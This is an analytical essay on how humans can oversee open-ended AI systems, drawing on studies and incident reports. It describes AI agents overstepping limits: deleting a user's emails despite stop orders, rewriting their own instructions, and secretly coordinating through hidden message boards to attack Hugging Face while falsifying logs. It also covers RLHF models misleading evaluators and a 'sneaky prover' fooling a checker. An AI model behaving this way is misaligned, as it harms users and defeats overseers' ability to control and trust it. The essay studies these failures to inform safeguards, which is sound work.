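Four grandmasters took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. They first solved puzzles on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report their results as percentages, but readers can work out the number of puzzles in each test from the paper's description.

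| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the shelter around Black's king. In one line of play, White could then give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still come out ahead. The grandmaster who studied this concept had solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

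The experiment comes close to testing learnability as Hughes and colleagues define it, because the grandmasters studied some of AlphaZero's choices and then tried to predict others. Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This suggests AlphaZero's play was learnable for them, but they still missed more than half the answers, so they did not understand it by any demanding standard. The score may understate what they learned, since they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

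The evidence is encouraging but limited. Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so practice or an easier second set could explain part of the gain. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The results show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not what share of them, because the researchers selected concepts that another AI could learn.

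One grandmaster still didn't learn a concept that involved gaining space on the board instead of winning back lost pieces. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying the concept, but rejected its move in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult or need more examples.

AlphaZero's training resembled that of AlphaGo, which Hughes and colleagues treat as open-ended for expert players. But the network in this study had finished training, so the grandmasters had time to study a player that did not change. A system still in training would have kept changing while they studied it.

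### What a whole profession learned from Go programs

Four players are too small a sample to show whether people in general learn from such systems. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. According to Scientific American, the quality of human decisions stayed fairly level for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo beat leading professionals in 2016 and 2017.

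Shin and colleagues also found that players began making previously unseen moves more often, and that these moves became associated with better decisions. Before AlphaGo's victories, new moves had on average contributed less to good play than familiar ones. The researchers suggest that the programs prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

Players had stayed at about the same level for many years before the programs appeared, so the programs probably caused the improvement. It is less clear whether players understood what they had learned. Shin and colleagues used a program to rate moves, so a professional who memorised an opening that the program rated highly would score well even without knowing why it works. The first professional to copy such a move would also count as having played something new.

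Sukwoong Choi and colleagues analysed nearly 750,000 moves and found that professional Go players made better decisions when they used strategies that a program had suggested, according to University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*. This finding does not show whether the players understood the strategies or copied them. Researchers could test this by giving players positions in which the usual machine move is a mistake and seeing who notices.

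The observers in both games were also unusually well prepared. They had spent most of their lives on one game whose rules never change, and they could test an idea by playing it. People who supervise a system that keeps inventing new kinds of artifact would have less relevant experience.

### When approval and correctness come apart

People learning from AlphaZero can usually assume that its moves are good, but overseers of a less reliable system have to judge each artifact. Training can make this harder or easier.

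Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Experiments in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) suggest that RLHF can teach a model to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when its answers are wrong.

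To test whether the reward was the cause, the researchers also trained question-answering models with a reward only for right answers, and programming models with a reward only for programs that passed every test. These models became correct more often, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The question-answering model was not rewarded for improving its explanations, which were mostly unconvincing, so the evaluators tended to say they were unsure.

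Making an answer more convincing may therefore not make it more correct, or vice versa. The researchers could measure this because they had the right answers and the tests, which also means that the artifacts didn't come from an open-ended process. Designers of an open-ended system have no such answers for its most original artifacts, so they may have to rely on human approval there without being able to check whether it is misleading them.

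### Training solutions to be easy to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make correct answers easier to recognise. They call a solution legible if its reasoning is clear and easy to check. Their method repeats three kinds of training:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
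3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts by mistake.

Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues then asked people to check solutions under time pressure. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, even though only small models had checked solutions during training. This is encouraging for human oversight because developers can run a small model millions of times, which would be impractical with human checkers.

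The method gives the helpful prover no reward for a correct solution that the small verifier can't follow. This discourages the prover from using advanced techniques, even where they would solve more problems. The problem should grow as the prover gets further ahead of the verifier. In an open-ended system it would mainly affect the most original artifacts, much like the acceptance gates that Cao and Yang criticise for discarding new ideas.

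People also got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The researchers knew which prover had written each solution, but someone overseeing a real system may not know whether that system resembles the helpful prover or the sneaky one. Legibility training therefore helps most when developers already have a reliable way to reward correctness.

Developers seem to have made little use of such methods since. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports progress in limited scenarios on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. But it says there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

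Even specialists can find it hard to judge AI-written proofs in research mathematics. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that leading mathematicians had set in their own fields. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After experts commented, OpenAI thought that at least five of the attempts were probably correct, but one it had been confident about was wrong, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports. Ten problems are too few to give an error rate, but even with only ten proofs to check, experts were still reviewing several when OpenAI reported these results.

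### How a software company kept up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose engineers began to produce much more with AI. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

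The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

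The number of pull requests with no human reviewer grew faster than their share of the total. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human reviewer. By the end, there were about 310 for every original 100, and 32 per cent of those, or roughly 99, had no human reviewer, nine times as many as at the start. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people were reviewing more than before but not keeping up with the increase in pull requests.

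Much of the extra work was approving pull requests without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but it seems unlikely that reviewers read twice as many of these larger changes with the same care and found nothing more to say.

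He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated review may have been an adequate substitute for human review, or human review may not have been preventing many of these problems. The researchers warn that these short-term measures miss undiscovered defects, serious incidents, and how hard the code will be to maintain.

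None of this shows whether the engineers still understood their code. An automated reviewer can catch a bug without anyone at the company knowing how the code works, and people will need that knowledge if they have to change direction or fix an unfamiliar failure.

The company isn't typical, because it placed no limits on spending for AI tools and encouraged engineers to use them. Developers also chose when to start, so the doubling doesn't reliably measure AI's effect. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. But reviewers had to deal with the whole increase, whatever caused it.

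The observers here were working engineers, and the artifacts were mostly features and fixes that the business wanted, so this wasn't an open-ended process. The case still shows how an organisation may respond when artifacts are produced faster than people can study them. In the earlier backlog example, unstudied gliders piled up because people insisted on studying each one, whereas this company mostly avoided a backlog by asking for less study.

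### Volume can defeat oversight before difficulty does

Other evidence suggests that the strain on reviewers is common. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a survey of 239 people, in which 77.8 per cent said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7 per cent called the increase moderate or significant. These figures are based on the respondents' own impressions. Bodkin and colleagues found in records from leading open-source AI projects that code output had increased while human review comments per line of code had fallen. Code from automated accounts received far fewer of these comments per line.

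Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. The company's experience supports this, since its engineers could presumably have understood most of its code if they had taken the time. In an open-ended system, volume and difficulty could increase together, because its artifacts may also become too strange to follow, as AlphaGo's play did for average players.

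Relying on AI may also make people learn more slowly. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Those with help understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they weren't significantly faster. If the same happens to reviewers, a company that hands more of its programming to AI may have people who can review less code each day. The developers in the experiments were learning something new, so experienced reviewers may be less affected.

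### 722 manuscripts in one day

Mathematics is a harder test, because a reviewer can't check a proof by running it like a program. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI said the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its strongest consumer service.

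Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Most reports put the share at 42 per cent, but they disagree about what it is a share of. *‘Pure insanity’* (Signal Desk, 2026) reports 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, apparently the number left after OpenAI withdrew three. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) applies the percentage to the 372 results, which would make about 156. Signal Desk's version is probably right, since 300 out of 719 comes to 42 per cent. Either way, more than half of the work had no complete machine check.

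Readers found errors almost at once. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Those 17 manuscripts are about 2 per cent of the total, but the error rate is unknown because nobody could have read the other 705 carefully in a few days. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

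Nobody seems to have published a count of the results that mathematicians have since confirmed. Infobae was still reporting corrections and conflicting opinions in late November. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

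If a specialist needs two weeks to check one manuscript, checking all 722 would take about 28 years of work, or about 16 years without the 300 that have Lean proofs. A hundred specialists could check the remaining manuscripts in about two months if they did nothing else, but they couldn't keep up if OpenAI published as many every month.

The process that produced the manuscripts was probably not open-ended. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a single agent generated almost every result from a single prompt, so the model wasn't building on a growing archive of its own proofs. But several mathematicians suspect that the model invented some of the questions, because these were so specialised or went against expert opinion. If it did, the process had one feature of an open-ended system.

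The sign error invalidated an argument in only one of the withdrawn manuscripts, but it also affected two related papers. If a system kept an archive of theorems and used each one to prove the next, a single error could spread to thousands of later results before anyone noticed.

### Verified proofs and understood proofs

A proof is verified when a reliable procedure has confirmed that each step follows, and understood when named people can explain why the result holds and predict, for instance, whether the same method would work on a slightly different problem. The four-colour theorem, which says four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, has been a familiar example of the difference since 1976. Its proof relies on a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians accept the theorem, but many would still like a proof that shows more clearly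 why four colours are enough.

Even verification may cover less than it seems to, because Lean, like Necula's proof checker, checks a proof only against the statement somebody wrote down, which may not be the one people care about. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

The formal proof may also differ from the one that people read. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.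 If so, mathematicians who study the paper are learning an argument that no computer has verified. Few people can read the code that contains the verified argument.

Some of the manuscripts are hard to follow even for the people who know the problem best. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper about one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, found the papers he looked at better at citing other mathematicians' work. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, so poor writing may explain some of the difficulty.

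An earlier case suggests that AI proofs aren't inherently too hard for people to follow. Scientific American reports that experts traced the main step of a proof by Astra, another OpenAI model, to ideas in two papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result creative and elementary. The experts could relate this proof to work they already knew, which would be harder with a proof that introduced new concepts.

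People can also do some of the explaining before publication. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its model generated the arguments for ten results released in August 2026, and the company helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness. Doing the same for 722 results would be much harder.

How much people need to understand a proof depends on what it is for. Engineers can rely on a checked safety proof without following its steps. But knowing that 300 theorems are true won't help researchers much in deciding what to work on next unless somebody can say what the theorems mean.

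## Reports from agents in real use

Unlike an unread proof, an agent connected to someone's email keeps acting whether or not anybody is following what it does. Reports of such agents going wrong can show that a particular failure is possible and how people noticed it. They can't show how often it happens, because unnoticed failures don't get reported and nobody counts the hours in which agents work normally.

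Press coverage distorts the picture further. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, lists twelve reports about one of the cases below. According to the database, a similar monitor run by the OECD gathers its incidents automatically from the news. A failure that embarrasses a famous company is therefore more likely to appear than one at a small business, such as a dentist losing her appointment book. *Agents of Chaos* says there is limited evidence about what goes wrong when agents run continuously and can modify themselves.

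Nobody has shown that any of these systems is fully open-ended. Sheth and colleagues, who collected several of the cases, describe them as showing "precursor dynamics". The agents ran for a long time, and some changed their own instructions or built on what other agents had written.

### The agent that lost an instruction

OpenClaw is free software for running a personal AI agent. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from Bau Lab at Northeastern University, describes agents that have their own files and memory, keep running when the user is away, and install tools as needed.

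In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. She told it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. The size of her inbox triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a conversation to make room for more. Yue says the agent lost her instruction at that point. It began deleting old emails, and carried on after she told it three times in three minutes to stop. Fortune (2026) reports that she had to run to the computer and stop it by hand. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced her account and a screenshot of her messages to the agent.

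Accounts of the damage differ. Fortune reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), which has an AI-written summary, says it deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* mentions only an attempt to delete them. The cause is also uncertain. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier removed every instruction she could find telling the agent to be proactive, but wrote that she might have missed one.

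Yue had tested the agent for weeks on a smaller inbox, where it behaved well. That test couldn't reveal a failure that occurs only when the conversation grows too long.

Yue's rule existed only as a sentence in the agent's working text, so the agent could lose it. The system should have been designed to enforce the rule outside that text. If the email program had refused to delete anything without her confirmation, losing the rule during compaction would have made no difference. She also needed a stop button that worked without the agent's cooperation, and a period during which she could recover deleted emails.

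These measures would very probably have helped. But under the confirmation rule, someone who must approve 800 deletions may soon approve them without looking, much as reviewers at the software company came to approve more changes without comment. Recovery is more dependable here because it still works after a careless approval.

### The agent that edited its own instructions

An OpenClaw agent reads a file called SOUL.md, which describes how it should behave. Sheth and colleagues report that one agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to this file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Their source is a guide to agent permissions from the vendor CrewClaw, so this is closer to an anecdote than a documented incident.

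However, the mechanism is plausible. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) confirms that agents can edit SOUL.md if they have write permission. It also reports earlier findings that an agent's behaviour depends mainly on this file and rather little on how other agents respond.

Some users choose to let an agent keep changing its behaviour, memory and permissions. ClawHub's *Openclaw Soul* (2026) is a registry page for an add-on that allows this. The registry's automated review advises people to install it only if they want an agent that evolves, and to choose conservative permissions first. The review examined the add-on's files without running it, so it couldn't show how an agent would change over a month of use.

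*Behavioral Determinants* also connects self-editing with hostile behaviour, citing Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a widely used charting library. Willison (2026) reports that an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent proposed a small speed improvement to the library. Shambaugh rejected it, and the agent published an attack on him. The attack alone doesn't show that the agent had made itself hostile, because its owner could have written hostile instructions.

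Both cases lacked a reliable record of who changed the instructions and when, and a rule that changes wait for the owner's approval. If the CrewClaw story is accurate, a message each morning showing the lines added overnight would have revealed the problem after one day instead of fourteen. The owner could then have restored the old file, as with the stored strategies in the misevolution experiments, but this wouldn't have recalled any messages the agent had already sent.

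Approving edits one at a time would help less if each edit looked reasonable on its own. Someone might accept "be more direct" and later "don't let people dismiss your work", and end up with an agent they would never have approved in one step. Comparing the current file with the original, as well as the previous version, would make the cumulative change easier to see.

### Drift on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, offers far more data than any single incident. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,335 agents there from 27 January to 28 February 2026. The agents wrote just over a million posts and about three million comments.

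To measure drift, they compared what agents wrote with their personas, the short descriptions agents give of themselves. They scored the similarity by representing the texts as lists of numbers, as in the Core War study. Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 over the first seven days. The second figure includes the first day's writing, so the average for days two to seven must have been somewhat lower, about 0.47 if agents wrote equal amounts every day.

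This is weaker evidence of drift than it appears, because agents that hardly followed their personas at the start could not drift far from them. When Feng and colleagues paired personas with randomly chosen content, the median similarity was 0.491, so the agents began only slightly above chance. The researchers also set a similarity threshold that 5 per cent of random pairings exceeded. Only 5.8 per cent of real posts and 11 per cent of real comments exceeded it.

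Spam may account for some of the decline. About 57 per cent of all posts were short coded messages for a token-trading scheme, and agents published more than 356,000 of them on 9 February alone. An agent that joined the scheme would seem to abandon its persona even if nothing else had changed. Other agents complained about the scheme in 305 of the 886 posts that discussed it in unrelated communities, but complaining gave them no way to stop the spam.

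Feng and colleagues also found that agents tended to post more after their most popular post, and that these later posts were less like their personas. They interpret this as a response to social rewards. Timing could explain part of the first finding, because an agent whose most popular post came early would have more posts after it even if popularity had no effect.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) is less alarming. It found that the meaning of agents' posts generally shifted only modestly, that the agents who posted most were the most stable, and that agents didn't shift in a common direction. The two studies are compatible if agents consistently wrote about things unrelated to their personas. Neither supports the idea that a whole population evolves together. Nearly two thirds of the posts in MoltNet received no comments, and only 0.5 per cent of its conversations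 included a reply to a reply, so most agents had little chance to influence each other.

It is also unclear how much of this behaviour came from the agents. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether posting on Moltbook is truly social or an "as-if performance". *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz. The report's title calls Moltbook a network that "Any Human Can Control", and its web address refers to an exposed database with millions of access keys. Anyone with such a key could presumably have posted as an agent. Owners can also tell their agents what to write, so an agent may have abruptly changed subject only because its owner became interested in tokens.

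The missing requirement was a trustworthy record of where each post came from, including the agent's instructions at the time and whether a person had asked for the post. Such a record would have let researchers tell an agent that changed by itself from one whose owner had rewritten its instructions, though it wouldn't have prevented drift. Without knowing which happened, designers can't tell whether they need to restrict the agents or the people using them. The record would have to be kept from the start, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it from a million finished posts.

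### About 1,200 agents and three investigators

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It meant the agents to work alone, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The best account of what the agents were doing is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked together at OpenAI's offices for six days in total.

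The agents had a fixed task, so this was not fully open-ended search. But their message board worked somewhat like an archive, since agents built on what others had posted there. The investigators judged that the group achieved things that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days, or nearly ten a minute. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and reasoned, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a piece of text, typically about three quarters of an English word). If the average transcript had two million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all.

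The investigators sometimes couldn't understand messages even after reading them, because they were full of abbreviations and names that the agents had made up. The investigators first thought that "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent. The records also had gaps. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, although all the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests.

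The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to other AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of their own, which were often hard to follow and didn't always highlight what mattered. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a plainly deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators asked another agent to check, it suggested the concern might be overstated because other agents had approved the action.

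The AI analysts also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. METR saw no sign that the analysts lied but couldn't rule it out. AI review reduced the backlog of transcripts but created a smaller backlog of reports, which people then had to trust or check. METR says it couldn't have done the investigation in the time available without this help, and that seems right. The conclusions are still less certain than they would be if people had read everything.

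OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem much earlier. This timeline comes from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and some forbidden internet access | Agents were still exchanging messages a month later |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents using such a board during a test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
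| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity made a shared software service fail, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert pointed to unusual activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked its agents to the break-in |

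Nearly eight weeks passed between the first observation and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says, more mildly, that in hindsight some signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't realise in early July that the message board existed or why the communication mattered. The people who had seen the separate signs apparently hadn't explained how they fit together to those who could have ordered a stop.

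Two design-stage requirements were missing. One was separation between agents, so that anything one agent wrote could reach another only through a channel that people had approved and were recording. This would probably have helped most, because the agents couldn't have built on each other's discoveries without sharing messages. Repairs in early July blocked particular routes, but within days agents had found another route through the same service. OpenAI later removed the service from that environment, which is closer to the separation required.

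The other was a stopping rule that didn't depend on someone fully understanding an alert. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI has since promised that staff will hear of problems within 30 minutes and that unresolved issues will pause the work automatically. Faster alerts alone would have changed little, since staff investigated the 27 June alert and decided to let the test continue. An automatic pause might not have helped either, if their decision had counted as resolving the issue. A stricter rule that stops the run after any unapproved communication between isolated agents, and lets only a senior person restart it, would plausibly have prevented the attack.

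OpenAI also reports that the automated reviewer in its products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Somebody would still have to act on those flags. OpenAI bases its claim on preliminary tests that it ran itself after the incident, and METR didn't assess the safeguards.

The tests gave agents a reason to look for other routes. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Letting agents report that a task seemed impossible, and rewarding them when they were right, might have removed much of the motive. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that the more serious kinds of unapproved communication had risen sharply during one training run. A safety case for training, a written argument that the training itself is safe, would have had to address this increase.

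METR's investigators worked out the agents' motives largely by reading their written reasoning, which may become less useful as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released that September, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. It also reports that OpenAI relies mainly on training the model to behave well, uses monitoring as an extra layer, and sees a need for audits that look beyond written reasoning. METR estimates that a full investigation of a misbehaving agent, including which training caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work, could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports. By comparison, the agents in July went from their first message to the attack in less than three days.

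## Design measures and how far each has been tested

Agents can act much faster than people can investigate them, so safety depends heavily on the measures designers build in before a system starts. Researchers have proposed many such measures but have tested few in anything close to a fully open-ended system. Much of the best evidence comes from programs that evolve other programs, which are only partly open-ended.

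### Output that people can read

FunSearch, the program that needed about a million attempts to find its packing method, writes its discoveries as short computer programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. People supply a scoring procedure and a skeleton, which is a program with one important piece missing. A language model receives two earlier versions of that piece and writes a new one. The system scores the new version and stores it if it runs properly. When several stored programs get identical results, the system is more likely to reuse the shorter ones.

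One of FunSearch's tasks was the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, so that no three of the points lie on a line. FunSearch evolved a function that gives each point a priority, and the skeleton added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. In eight dimensions, only 4 of 140 runs found a set of 512 points, which was larger than any known before. The researchers then simplified the function by hand until they had an explicit description of the set.

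Reading the code helped even more on the related problem of combining small cap sets into large ones. The researchers noticed that one program treated twelve coordinates as four similar groups of three. They restricted the search to solutions with this kind of symmetry, which made the search space much smaller and let them try higher dimensions. Mathematicians measure progress on this problem by a lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow. The bound was 2.2180 before the first program raised it to 2.2184, and the symmetric search then raised it to 2.2202. One of the new solutions contains 237,984 vectors, but a few lines of code generate all of them.

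This is good evidence that a readable form helps people, because the researchers used what they understood to get a better result. But they had built the system themselves, and they didn't test whether other mathematicians could predict what the programs would do. Being easier to read than a list of 237,984 vectors is also a weak standard.

Designers have to choose the skeleton and the scoring procedure before the run. The skeleton excludes any program with a different overall structure, which limits novelty somewhat. In practice, using a skeleton improved the results, because the language model didn't waste attempts rewriting parts that people already knew how to write. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best when a computer can score candidates quickly, the score shows gradual improvement, and people can isolate one piece to evolve. A system that invents its own problems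 would often meet none of these conditions.

AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, uses a group of language models to improve an algorithm by changing its code directly (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used the system for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. One experiment can run for days and generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. The programs were in Python, which many people can read, but that didn't help much at such lengths. The mathematicians mostly judged progress by the scores, the mathematical objects the programs built, and pictures of those objects.

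Some of AlphaEvolve's programs are short enough to understand. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that one of them, a simple rule for assigning work to computers, had been running in its data centres for over a year and recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources on average. The company says that human-readable code made the rule easier to interpret, debug and predict. This is plausible, but the claim comes from the company itself, which gives no measurements of those benefits.

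Even a short program that a reader fully understands may explain less than people hope. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve mostly evolved programs that search for mathematical objects, instead of writing the objects down directly. Reading such a program shows how the computer looked for an object but may not show why the object works. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict how players behave in a game, and warns that these programs may not match the real causes of the behaviour.

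### Limits on size and change

Designers could limit how long a program may be, or how far each artifact may differ from its parent. Sheth and colleagues propose these limits, which they call complexity or novelty budgets, so that people can still review the artifacts, but they don't test them.

Suppose that reviewers can read 2,000 changed lines of code a day and the system makes ten accepted changes a day. Each change can then be at most 200 lines long. If the system speeds up to 40 changes a day, the limit has to fall to 50 lines. The designers must decide before the run how to count a change, who will read it, and whether the system has to wait when the reviewers fall behind.

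This limit prevents a review backlog, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the result. In a year of 250 working days, the system would make 2,500 changes and alter up to 500,000 lines. Somebody would have read every line, but probably different people on different days. The changes would also form about 3.1 million pairs, and a reviewer who approved one change in March can't have considered how it would interact with another in October. The glider program has the same difficulty, because even if a glider's wings can be only 1 per cent longer than its parent's, wings can double in length in 70 generations.

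A second limit would help by stopping the system after every 20,000 changed lines, or ten days in this example, until a named group of people can explain the whole program and predict how it behaves in new cases. The distance would then count from the last version that people understood, and the wing rule could work the same way. The drawback is that the system would pause every two weeks, and the pauses may get longer as the program grows.

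A small change is also hard to define. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, with 100 rounds in each run. A language model sorted more than 10,000 edits into nine types, the most common of which just adjusted numbers in the program. The odds of raising the score were about 3.6 times as high for edits that brought in outside software as for other edits, but there were only 104 of these edits and the language model was unreliable at recognising them. Such an edit may be only one line long and still add thousands of lines that no reviewer looks at, so a limit on the size of changes should count everything the new line brings in.

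Changes to a program's basic structure had about 1.55 times the odds of raising the score. These edits are probably longer than adjustments to numbers, so a tight limit on length would tend to block some of the more useful changes and allow the most common ones. Pelleriti and colleagues didn't compare different limits, so nobody knows how much a given limit would reduce novelty.

Another finding suggests an easier way to save reviewers' time. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines of code the system added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. A review tool could mark these copies so that reviewers could concentrate on the rest, which would be about 140 lines in a 200-line change. They would still have to give the marked lines some attention, since an old line may do something different in a new place.

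The researchers also took programs from the middle of a run, kept their structure fixed, and tuned the numbers in each with a standard method, using only 24 trials. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the full run. On problems like these mathematical ones, designers could stop changing the structure early, let people study it, and then change only the numbers. They would lose little of the score, but they would miss any new ideas that would have appeared later in the run.

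### Staying near what is known to be safe

A limit on change keeps an artifact close to its parent, but the parent may itself be dangerous. Sheth and colleagues also suggest keeping exploration within a certain distance of behaviour known to be safe.

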